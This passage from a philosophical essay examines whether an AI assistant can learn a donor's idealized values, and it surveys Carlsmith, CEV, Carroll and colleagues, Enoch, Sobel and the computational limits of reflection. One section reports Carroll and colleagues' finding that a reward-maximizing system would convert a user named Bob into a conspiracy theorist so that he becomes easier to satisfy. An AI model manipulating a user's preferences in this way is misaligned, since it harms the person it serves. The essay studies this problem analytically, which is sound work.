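Nearly everyone who defends idealization wants the idealized person to have full information, or at least all the relevant information. Carlsmith points out that no human head could hold it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe can create either this world or a world of happy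 puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. By hypothesis, ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the same idealization procedure, but that doesn't tell him whether galaxy Joe has recognized something precious or his judgment has gone badly wrong.

His other case, which needs no exotic technology, is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would convert him too. Should his idealization include reading it? He now regards the book as something like brainwashing, but after reading it he would regard it as an insight. The assistant can know both views in advance, but that doesn't settle which is right.

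One possible test is to distrust any influence that works regardless of its content, such as that of an orator who can persuade people of anything. Carlsmith finds some merit in this test but thinks it is too narrow. The novel passes it because the novel's effect depends on its content. Some ordinary attachments come close to failing it, since people tend to love their home town whichever town it is.

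### Three ways to choose the procedure

An engineer could try to pick the procedure without consulting the donor's attitudes. Carlsmith considers full information the most promising candidate, because a person who has it can learn nothing more from the world. He still has doubts, partly because some people don't want the truth and would choose to deceive themselves if they could. The procedure also seems to lose its authority when we apply it to other creatures. It would be odd for someone deciding whether to put down his dog to ask what the dog would want with a brain the size of a galaxy, and it isn't obvious why humans are different.

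Full information also leaves most of the idealizing process unspecified. If Hume was right, a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts alone. He still has to balance his intuitions against his principles, and someone has to decide how much weight to give simplicity. One suggestion is to use the standards of reasoning that work in physics or statistics, where people can check the results. Carlsmith replies that simplicity may be a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, but that this gives no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about values. Similarly, the facts give no reason to prefer reflecting in a calm mood to reflecting in an agitated one.

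The engineer could instead use the procedure that the donor endorses. This fits the idea that his values should be his own, but he may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about where to give. It also gives some of his attitudes authority over others without justification. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and wishes that she didn't. Idealizers usually keep the wish and remove the malice, but both are desires, and it is unclear why a desire about another desire should take priority. And if the donor's present view of reflection determines the procedure, that view can't be wrong. A man who trusts only one preacher would get an idealized self who had listened only to that preacher.

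The answer that he wouldn't choose that procedure if he were better informed is circular. It appeals to his idealized attitudes, so we would have to idealize him before we could ask him how to idealize him. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that the person who comes out of it approves of it, sets a standard that is far too easy to meet. The egoist approves of having read the novel, galaxy Joe approves of having grown, and someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

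Adding more checks doesn't settle which procedure to use either. Suppose we define the donor's values as whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith would ask why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years. Because the output is supposed to define the truth about the donor's values, any procedure that someone could improve seems like the wrong one to choose.

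### The same two arguments in two orders

Even if everyone agreed that the donor should have full information, they would still have to decide in what order the donor receives it. Carlsmith suspects that the order could matter a great deal, as it does in ordinary life. For example, someone might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, and end up reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians.

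To see how this could happen, suppose the donor now scores the theatre at 9 and malaria nets and animal welfare at 4 each, and is about to hear two arguments. One is that a child's life matters equally wherever the child lives, which supports nets. The other is that suffering matters whoever feels it and $1,000 can help a very large number of hens, which supports animal welfare.

The argument he hears first adds 8 to its cause and halves the effect of the other, which adds only 4. If he hears the argument for the children first, he comes to think of charity as something people owe each other, so the argument for the hens moves him less. If he hears the argument for the hens first, he gets used to counting how many creatures his money helps, so the argument for the children moves him less.

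| | Theatre | Nets | Animal welfare | Half to nets, half to animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The donor now | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nets argument first | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Animal argument first | 9 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Suppose the order in which a donor hears two arguments affects which cause he ends up supporting. He gives to malaria nets after hearing them in one order and to animal welfare after hearing them in the other. In both cases he has heard the same things and made no factual or logical mistake.

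Thinking for longer might not lead the donor to the same conclusion regardless of which argument he hears first. Suppose he keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, each time with half the force of the time before. If he starts with nets, his scores approach 14.7 for nets and 9.3 for animals, and if he starts with animals, the two figures swap. After this longer reflection, both causes beat the theatre in either order, but which cause he ranks first still depends on where he started, even though his view is stable. The example shows only that reflection can fail to converge, and experiments are needed to find out whether real people's reflection does converge.

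### When the assistant changes the donor

So far the donor has changed only in the assistant's model of him. An assistant that talks to him every week may also change the man himself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, studies this situation. Engineers usually describe a system's task with a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how he evaluates events, including his beliefs and emotions. The probabilities become

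T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can change both the world, from s to s′, and the person, from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach. They assume that the system already knows all the reward functions and how each action would change them, so the ambiguity doesn't come from ignorance about the person.

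In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He never wants to see them now, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system maximizes his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Showing him the first theory scores −100 because he hates it, but it also converts him, so each later one scores 100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the system plans far enough ahead, and the average reward after the change is higher than any it could get without the change, then every optimal policy makes the change.

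They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences count.

| Notion of alignment | Which preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Permits any influence that he approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Can lock them in, or make his later self miserable |
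| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping him improve his preferences, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
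| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still change him |
| ParetoUD | All the sets he could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as well as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what can go wrong with initial reward. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy it made him.

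Carroll and colleagues put CEV in the privileged category. They don't object to such a target if someone picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt whether anyone can do that in complicated settings. The mathematics alone may not identify the right choice, because we can judge the influence differently when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. For instance, if we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child resents now but would be grateful for later, continuing the influence looks much better. They also consider only the cognitive states a person could actually reach. Idealized states may be out of reach, and including them would require further judgments about which states count.

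In a reply to this work, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that requiring every possible version of a person to approve "collapses alignment into triviality". It proposes limits on how a system may change someone. For example, the system may shift his preferences only so far and so fast relative to a baseline, and it may not make his factual beliefs less accurate. The paper also requires reflective endorsement, which it measures by how dissatisfied the person is, in his final state, with the whole course of events.

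By itself, this last requirement would allow the egoist novel, since its readers are content. The limit on speed might rule the novel out, but it could also rule out a single conversation that persuades the donor to fund malaria nets. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits and baseline are normative choices and not uniquely correct. For example, how a person would have developed without the system may be a bad baseline if he was developing an addiction.

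### Acting only where the procedures agree

If no procedure is privileged, the assistant could run several and act only where they agree. An option is robust if every admissible procedure, meaning every one that counts, favours it over the alternatives. CEV already acts only where different people's wishes agree, and a personal assistant could treat the different people one donor might become in the same way.

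Arbital also argues that if people's extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them and should rethink it. A procedure would be suspect, for example, if it found no coherent wish to avoid being eaten by a paperclip maximizer. But the article warns against trying a dozen definitions until one seems to work, because that one would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

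Suppose the admissible procedures for the donor are the two orders in the table. None of the four options is robust, because one order favours nets and the other favours animals. If the only options are the theatre and splitting the money, the split is robust because it scores 10 to the theatre's 9 in both orders, although neither order ranks it first among all four. So robust agreement can support a real change, but what it supports depends on which options are available.

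Whether an option is a robust improvement also depends on which procedures are admissible. If we add the donor as he is now, as ParetoUD would, no robust improvement on the theatre remains, because he scores the theatre at 9 and the split at 4. The same could happen if we add a procedure in which he reads the novel, since as an egoist he might keep funding the theatre for the sake of his plaque. Adding a procedure can remove robust options but never create them. If only one procedure is admissible, every option it favours is robust, whereas admitting every procedure, including brainwashing and blows to the head, would leave no robust options.

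Robust agreement among a person's idealized selves probably rules out some terrible options. Carlsmith expects that few of his possible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks, and none of the remotely plausible ones would torture cats. Nearly every version of the donor would object if his money went to a bankrupt theatre's creditors. But an assistant that merely understood his intentions would avoid these mistakes too. Idealization was supposed to help with choices like the one between the theatre, the nets and the hens, where agreement is least likely.

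Doing nothing isn't neutral either. If the procedures for idealizing the person's values disagree and the assistant leaves the standing payment in place, the theatre will receive it again in December.

### Averaging, or accepting any good answer

The assistant could also give each procedure a probability of being the right one and choose the option with the highest expected score. If p is the probability that hearing the nets argument first is the right procedure, then nets have an expected score of 8 + 4p and animals have 12 − 4p, so the assistant chooses nets if p is above a half. This method always gives an answer, even when the procedures disagree.

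It is hard to say what p is a probability of. If there is a right procedure but nobody knows which, p can measure our evidence about it. If there is no right procedure, p is only a weight that somebody chose, and here that weight determines where the money goes. The method also assumes that the scores of different idealized donors are on the same scale. If hearing about the hens first makes the donor feel everything twice as strongly, his scores will double and count for too much in the average unless somebody rescales them.

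Bargaining might avoid some of these problems. Arbital discusses Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different ethical theories can spend most of their influence on the decisions they care about most. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in one version, in which a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of the delegates want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad for the others as a heaven would be good. The 1% chance of hell is then about as bad as the 99% chance of heaven is good, so the others would concede almost anything to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use that fallback. Some bargaining rules are clearly worse than others, but the designers still have to choose among the rest.

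A more relaxed reply is that the assistant needs only a good answer, not the best one. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this. Many useful concepts are vague. Some men are bald, for example, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. They point out that people help friends whose preferences are changing, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of which preferences count.

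This reply seems right about the donor's $1,000. If careful thought would lead him to either nets or animal welfare, neither gift is a disaster. The reply is less convincing where the acceptable answers are very far apart, as with galaxy Joe's mirrors and the puppies. It also weakens the case for a reflective learner. If any answer that survives some reasonable procedure is good enough, the theatre may be too, since the donor could surely reflect in some reasonable way and stay loyal to it. The assistant could then no longer tell him that his values require him to stop giving to it.

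### Who decides which procedures count

Each of these replies needs somebody to draw up a list of procedures, set their weights or say what is good enough. The three ways of choosing a procedure also apply to choosing the list, with the same problems. The list is somewhat easier to agree on, because almost everyone would leave out blows to the head, but it is harder to decide whether the novel belongs on it.

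The same problem arises in choosing whose wishes CEV should extrapolate. The Arbital article proposes including everyone now alive, partly because that is an obvious group for people to settle on. In a comment on the article, Christiano replied that others could argue for weighting people by their present influence, or for including the dead, future generations or animals, and that no option is obvious enough to end the argument. In case most people turn out to be selfish at heart, the article also proposes a vote on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote went against the result, the system would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. That may be a sensible precaution, but it amounts to removing some inputs because of the results they produce.

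In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggests a gradual approach. He agrees that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but he thinks people can often find a version of themselves whom they would trust more than they trust themselves now, for instance one who isn't busy fending off catastrophe. That version could choose the next small improvement, and each later version could do the same. This is stricter than self-ratification, because someone has to approve each change before it happens, and the altruist would presumably refuse to read the novel. But Christiano expects the method to stop being useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems, leaving open the harder question of which kinds of idealization are best. He also thinks even the simple early steps involve value judgments, since they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

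Carlsmith concludes that at some point the person has to choose. The thought that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, distressed a friend of his. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. On this view idealized selves are advisers, and the donor decides how far to trust each one. An assistant could show him where several versions of himself would send the money and ask which he finds most convincing, but it would still have to decide which version to show him first.

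## The missing ground truth for idealized views

Suppose the donor and his assistant have agreed on a hypothetical procedure in which he gets all the relevant facts and ten years to think about them. The assistant predicts that he would then give $700 to malaria nets and $300 to the theatre. An engineer would normally check this prediction against the ground truth, the correct answer used to score a learner's estimate. A weather model's ground truth for Tuesday is Tuesday's weather. But the donor isn't going to spend ten years on this question, so nobody will see what he would have concluded.

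Critics make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The practical complaint is that engineers have no labels, meaning correct answers for training or testing the assistant. There may be a definite fact about what the donor would conclude, but nobody observes it. The philosophical complaint is that if the donor's idealized attitudes make things valuable for him, rather than tracking something that was already true, nothing outside the idealization procedure could show that it had gone wrong. A flawless simulation of the donor would answer only the practical complaint.

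### The watch and the time

Subjectivists hold that a thing is good for a person because he has the right sort of desire for it. Most of them count the desires he would have if he were better informed, rather than his actual desires, which may rest on mistakes. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argued that they have no good reason to make this substitution.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes Enoch's central example, in which someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge his watch's battery. The time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to match it. Carlsmith makes the same point about an ideal judge of the time, who is ideal because her judgment matches the actual time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a stopped watch would always be right, and its owner would not have this reason to charge it. Giving the donor facts and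 a quiet room seems like charging the battery, but if his responses determine what is valuable for him, it is unclear why his informed response should count for more than his current one.

Enoch also considered the argument that informed desires give more plausible answers than actual ones about what is good for people. He granted this for the sake of argument, but thought that a theory needs more support than that, and that subjectivists who start from actual desires and then correct the bad results are just patching their theory. Another reason for idealizing is that people try to imagine their options fully before they trust their desires. Enoch replied that they do so because they implicitly believe in facts about value that are independent of them. He allowed an exception for philosophers who think our ordinary ideas about value are confused and offer a replacement. Sobel points out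 that many leading defenders of idealization presented their views this way, so the exception is large.

An engineer could also use the exception, because she is choosing a target for a machine and doesn't need to analyse what people ordinarily mean by "good". She would still have to justify the target, and she couldn't do that by showing that the procedure gives correct answers.

Sobel's own reply is probably the best published defence of idealization against Enoch. He asks how one would find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person clean his palate between samples, make sure he was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester doesn't have to assume that there is a right answer apart from what the taster ends up preferring. The precautions improve the test by giving the taster an accurate idea of what each flavour is like, and information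 does the same for larger choices. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel says that her desire is, in a sense, for the marriage she falsely imagines and not for the one she would get. The purpose of idealizing is to give people what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option.

This reply partly restores the ground truth. If the assistant tells the donor that the theatre's school matinees leave the children bored, he can attend one and check. But once his picture of the options is accurate, his desires have no further fact to match, because whatever he then wants is the answer. The reply also justifies less than most proposals need. It supports giving the donor an accurate forecast of the theatre and the nets, but it gives no obvious reason to make him calmer or more self-controlled while he chooses between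 them. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

The idealized donor would also lack a standard. Carlsmith imagines someone who believes that a thing is good if he would think it good with full information, and who then gets full information. To decide whether pleasure is good, he has to ask whether he would think so with full information. Since he now has full information, he is just asking whether he thinks pleasure is good, which is the question he was trying to answer.

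In a reply to a comment on his essay, Carlsmith explains why he once thought the philosophical dispute made little practical difference. Reflection might determine our values, or values might be independent of us, with reflection finding them either always or only sometimes. In each case, reflecting carefully seems to be the best anyone can do. He has since become less comfortable with this argument because he thinks views about the nature of value affect moral questions at many points. The argument is also less reassuring for an engineer than for a person reflecting on their own values, because if reflection sometimes misses the truth about value, a machine that perfectly predicts the results of reflection will repeat those mistakes, and no test of its predictions will detect them.

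### One mind and every possible life

Sobel's defence depends on the perfect forecast, but he had earlier been one of several philosophers who doubted that anyone could have one. They were criticizing the full-information account, which says that a person's good is what he would want if he fully understood the lives open to him. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, examined Richard Brandt's version, in which an imaginary person goes through "cognitive psychotherapy" by repeatedly and vividly picturing every available fact that would have a specific effect on his desires. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati published another critique in 1995. Sobel later wrote that he, Velleman and Rosati could not see how one person could have a perfect forecast of every option.

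Sobel gives the example of someone who wants to know what her first kiss would have been like with each of several people. If she kisses them all, only one of those kisses is her first. Similarly, the donor can't know what it is like to have stood by one theatre for forty years if he has also spent those years moving from charity to charity.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the general argument that he finds in Sobel and Rosati.

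1. To be fully informed, a person must know how events would feel from within each kind of life he could have.
2. To compare those experiences, he must occupy all of these points of view at once.
3. Some points of view exclude each other.
4. So nobody could be fully informed in this sense.

Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the account as usually stated, but that one version escapes it. If the argument succeeds, the practical objection becomes stronger, because the assistant would be trying to predict the opinion of somebody who couldn't exist, and no amount of data could make the prediction right.

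An engineer might give each life to a separate simulated donor and let them vote. No one donor would then have to keep all the lives in mind, but none could compare his own life with the others, and somebody would have to choose the voting rule. A better reply is to ask for less information. To decide where $1,000 should go, the donor may only need a good idea of four or five charities, which he can get without living every life open to him. The objection is much more serious for an ambitious system meant to learn how he would rank entire futures.

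### Whether the fully informed donor speaks for the actual one

Even if a fully informed version of the donor could exist, the actual donor might wonder why he should listen to that version. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics, enjoys proving difficult theorems, and wants to work on a hard problem. That desire has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

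Peter Railton's version of the account avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. A person's good is what his fully informed self would want him to want, given his actual situation. Shemmer objects that this version doesn't specify what standard the adviser should use. The adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent means aiming at someone's good, which is what the account was meant to define.

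Shemmer also imagines an adviser who goes through a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. The adviser now wants the actual person to convert, but that person has no reason to agree. Shemmer suggests that the adviser should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, because someone that person has good reason to trust could see the case for it. He thinks the only coherent reading of Railton's theory includes a limit of this kind, but he argues that even this reading doesn't match our ordinary idea of a person's good.

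Rosati objects that a person may not recognise the adviser, her fully informed self, as herself. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati begins from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A woman who hears that her fully informed self wants something for her may answer that this self is "not really her". As Shemmer reports, Rosati allows that the informed self could still have authority if its point of view addresses the concerns that made the woman want a wider view. But full information would change her a great deal, and Rosati worries that it might give her traits she would find repugnant.

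The thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends the account against part of this criticism. It argues that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already among her motives, so the account can include them. This helps the donor if he has a fairly clear ideal, but it leaves open what he should do if the information would change that ideal.

A commenter on Arbital's article about CEV responds to another of Sobel's objections, that a perfect self might find the actual person's life so inferior that it would recommend death. The commenter proposes giving the better self only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. That self would regard the person as misinformed, not hopeless, and would know how the person could improve things. The restriction also has a practical advantage, because it keeps the target closer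 to people whom somebody might actually observe.

### From a week's thought to ten years'

Even if the donor's idealized view is well defined and he has good reason to follow it, an engineer still has to test whether the assistant can predict it.

A researcher might ask 500 donors where they want to give, show them good information about charities, and ask again after an hour and after a week. She could then train an assistant on 400 of the donors and check its predictions for the other 100. The donors' answers are real labels, and a system that predicted them badly would be a poor guide to what people would want after much more reflection.

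Suppose the typical donor leaves $900 of his $1,000 with his original charity after one hour of thought, and $800 after ten hours spread over a week. At least two models fit these results perfectly. In one, each tenfold increase in thinking time takes another $100 from that charity, and in the other, his view settles after ten hours.

| Hours of thought | If his view keeps drifting | If his view settles |
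|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | $900 |
| 10 | $800 | $800 |
| 100 | $700 | $800 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $800 |

Ten years of thought at about twenty hours a week is roughly 10,000 hours. At that point the two models' predictions differ by $300, even though their scores on the engineer's test are identical. A 100-hour study could separate them, but it couldn't rule out a third model, in which the donor drifts in the same way until the thousandth hour and then decides that loyalty to a charity is sentimental. Any longer study she runs will also end before the point she wants to predict.

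Extrapolation often works when the same process continues, but there is reason to doubt that long reflection is the same process as short reflection. In an hour, a donor can learn that the theatre spent his gift on the lobby without changing his goals. Over ten years, his goals might change, and so might his idea of what counts as a good argument. Tests of short reflection mostly sample the first kind of change, in which a person learns new facts but keeps his goals.

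Carlsmith describes a similar loss of confidence. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. Then he imagines the ghost making copies of itself, altering its mind and building a civilization. He trusts the early ghosts a great deal, but as they become stranger, he finds it harder to say whether they are still good guides, and eventually he doubts that the question has an answer.

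The engineer could also wait ten years and go back to her 500 donors. She would then have some long-range labels, but they would reflect what had happened to the donors in the meantime, including divorces, illnesses and whatever their AI assistants had been telling them. Arbital describes a similar problem with having an AI predict what people will think in a thousand years and treating that as moral progress. The AI would itself influence the answer, and without its influence people might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. A later opinion is a usable label only if somebody can judge that the change was an improvement. Each donor also lives through the ten years only once, so nobody can see what he would have concluded if he had met the same arguments in a different order.

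### Looking at the answer

People could still read the prediction even if nobody can score it. Arbital discusses whether they should, the choice the ancient Greeks face in its example, under the heading "Moral hazard vs. debugging". The moral hazard is that people may be tempted to override the result, while debugging means using the output to train the system better or catch a disaster.

The donor would face the same choice. Suppose the assistant tells him he would give all $1,000 to improve the lives of hens, and he is appalled. The model may have a bug, or it may be right and he is appalled because he hasn't done the thinking yet. He would feel the same way in both cases. If he sends the prediction back until he gets one he likes, he is using his present judgment as the standard and taking only suggestions from the ten simulated years. If he accepts the prediction without reading it, he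 will miss any bug.

A user could ask the assistant to explain its conclusion about what he would want on reflection. This works well when an evening's explanation convinces him, but such a conclusion is at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, and he might have reached it by reading a good argument. Conclusions at a long distance are, by definition, incomprehensible to his present self. Arbital adds that looking inside the extrapolation procedure at all may be dangerous, since a simulated future could contain things that hack the mind of anyone who sees them.

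Arbital suggests having a single judge review the output and answer only "proceed" or "stop". The judge would sit in a room with explosives that go off if he answers "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing beyond his answer. This would give most judges a strong reason to answer "proceed", and even a fearless judge could only compare the output with his current views.

Suppose that one in ten attempts to build the procedure is sound, and that the judge approves every sound result and catches 90% of the flawed ones. In a hundred attempts, he approves 10 sound results and 9 flawed ones, so 47% of the results he approves are flawed. If, like the Greeks, he also rejects half of the sound results because they shock him, the figure rises to 64%. More attempts make it more likely that he will approve something, but they don't reduce the share of approved results that are flawed.

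Arbital's other safeguard is a vote based on the contributors' extrapolated wishes, which keeps the programmers' present opinions out of the check. But the programmers would use the same method to extrapolate those wishes and to produce the result being voted on, so an error in the method could corrupt both.

People don't usually treat their methods of reflection so rigidly. Carlsmith points out that someone who learns that his favourite method would lead him to give up a value he cherishes can count this against the method. In the case of the hens, the donor could likewise give his dismay some weight without treating it as final. That seems sensible, but the engineer still has no score, because no rule determines how much weight the donor's dismay deserves.

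### Estimating what nobody observes

Proponents can reply that scientists routinely estimate unobserved quantities. Arbital describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million but could still agree to let a superintelligence settle the question using probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses. The article expresses the hope that people who disagree about values could likewise agree on a method for working them out, though it notes that such agreement is easier before the answer is known.

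The reply does show that a quantity can be knowable even if nobody observes it directly. But an electron's mass affects many experiments, so a physicist with the wrong figure will make some wrong predictions. Geologists can date a rock with several isotopes that decay at different rates, and if the dates disagree, they have reason to suspect a mistake. The donor's ten years of thought never happen, so they leave no such evidence.

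The nearest equivalent would be a theory of how people reflect. It would also predict what the donor will say next month, which arguments will move him, and how people have changed their minds over decades. If it got all of these right, including the surprising ones, its ten-year prediction would deserve some trust. A network that has only learned to match people's answers after a week would not deserve the same trust. Even a successful theory would not answer Enoch's objection, because its success would show only that the assistant can predict what the donor would come to want.

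Christiano's method of small steps, in which each version of a person approves the next, is meant to remove the need to check the end point. But only the first approval comes from a real person. The donor can say whether he trusts a version of himself with one more month of thought. After that, the assistant has to predict what the one-month donor would say about the two-month donor, so the practical complaint about missing ground truth applies to every later approval. Small errors also add up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance that a hundred steps all go right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

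Approval can also be a poor guide even when every prediction of it is accurate. Carlsmith imagines bliss-producing machines whose users regularly come to think that time in them is the highest good. A man might try one for an hour out of curiosity, and each hour might lead him to approve of the next. The donor could avoid relying on predicted approvals by taking the steps himself, perhaps moving $100 of his gift each year and seeing whether he regrets it. Every approval would then be real, but he would have to wait ten years to find out what he would approve of by then.

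The most modest reply is that people can recognise clear failures without a full standard. An editor can find a spelling mistake in a novel without knowing how the novel should end. If the assistant reported that the donor would spend his money on bricks to eat, everyone would look for the bug. Such checks are useful, particularly against the worst outcomes, and work best on things that people in almost any place or period would reject. The Greeks were confident that a future without glorious deaths was a clear failure, which is a reason to keep the list of clear failures short. A short list would rule out the bricks, but it would allow either a prediction of $700 for nets or one of $700 for hens.

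## What idealization costs to compute

Even if the donor is willing to trust a prediction that nobody can check, someone has to produce it. The case for a reflective value learner assumes that the computation is feasible, which critics can dispute.

1. An assistant can act on the donor's idealized values only if it can work them out, at least roughly, with the money and time available.
2. To work them out, somebody has to pay people to reflect, simulate their reflection on a computer, or search for the set of values that fits together best.
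3. All of these cost too much, except for very simple questions.
4. So the assistant can't act on his idealized values.

The third premise lumps together wages, the price of running a model and the length of a search. Cheaper computers would reduce some of these much more than others.

### Paying people to think

Suppose an engineer wants 10,000 human judgments about charitable gifts to train an AI assistant. If each takes a minute, the whole set takes about 167 hours. If people spend three hours reading and arguing before each judgment, it takes 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's full-time work. At $20 an hour, the quick judgments cost about $3,300 and the careful ones $600,000.

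A large AI company could pay $600,000. But if each judgment had to follow ten years of part-time thought, or about 10,000 hours, the labels would cost $2 billion. They would also take ten years to arrive, however much the company paid.

She can manage with fewer labels if she assumes more. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023) gives a standard formula from learning theory. Suppose a learner has a list of |H| hypotheses, one of which is correct. To keep its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs about

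n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

labelled examples. Suppose the list has 1.1 trillion accounts of the donor's values, one for every way of accepting or rejecting 40 considerations. For the assistant to be 99% sure of answering at least 95% of questions correctly, it needs about 650 labels. That is 11 hours of work at a minute per label, 1,950 hours at three hours per label, and 6.5 million hours at ten years per label. So a huge number of hypotheses doesn't require a huge number of labels, and most of the expense comes from the thinking behind each one.

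The formula assumes that the correct account is on the list and that later questions resemble the labelled ones. Stenseke concludes that the main difficulty in machine learning of morality is justifying such assumptions, not doing the computing. These assumptions are again normative, and the engineer can't justify them with a bigger budget.

### Forty considerations

Many philosophers think of reflection as making one's views fit together. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned this idea into a mathematical problem. A person must accept or reject each element in a set, which can include principles, particular judgments, goals and possible actions. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, and the person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint links two that conflict, and the person satisfies it by accepting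 exactly one. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent set of choices is the one that satisfies the greatest total weight. Thagard and Verbeurgt count Rawls's reflective equilibrium as a problem of this kind.

Suppose the donor is considering four elements: funding the theatre, funding malaria nets, a principle of loyalty to charities he has long supported, and a principle that a child's life matters equally everywhere. The theatre and the nets compete for the same money, so they have a negative constraint between them, with weight 5. Loyalty fits the theatre with weight 4, and equality fits the nets with weight 5. Loyalty and equality fit each other with weight 2, because he thinks of both as ways of taking other people seriously.

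| He accepts | He rejects | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre, loyalty | Nets, equality | 14 |
| Nets, equality | Theatre, loyalty | 14 |
| Nets, equality, loyalty | Theatre | 12 |
| All four | Nothing | 11 |

Two opposite divisions reach the highest possible score, 14. The constraints specify only whether two elements belong on the same side, so swapping everything accepted with everything rejected can leave the score unchanged, a flaw that van Rooij and Wright point out in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*. The engineer could break the tie by requiring the donor to accept equality, but then her requirement would determine where the money goes.

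With four elements there are 16 divisions to check. With 40 there are about 1.1 trillion, which a computer checking a billion a second would finish in 18 minutes. It would need about 37 years for 60 elements and about 40 trillion years for 100. Thagard and Verbeurgt call 100 elements a small problem, and a person has thousands or millions of beliefs.

Even a method that avoids checking every division would probably be slow in some cases, because Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a large family of famous problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of elements, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

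Stenseke surveys similar results for other parts of moral reasoning. An agent who wants the best order for 20 actions has about 2.4 quintillion orders to choose from. Working out the probable consequences of an action from a general model of causes is also intractable. Some planning problems, in which the agent sees only part of its situation and has no time limit, are undecidable, so no program can solve all of them even with unlimited time. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is less damaging than it sounds, because people manage to pack a bag for a trip, which he mentions as a problem of the same general type.

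### Whether typical cases are hard

Proponents can reply that NP-hardness is about the worst case. It implies that no fast method handles every possible set of constraints, but the donor's own set may be easy. Suppose his 40 considerations fall into eight groups of five, with no constraints between groups. The assistant can then solve each group separately and check 8 × 32 = 256 divisions instead of 1.1 trillion.

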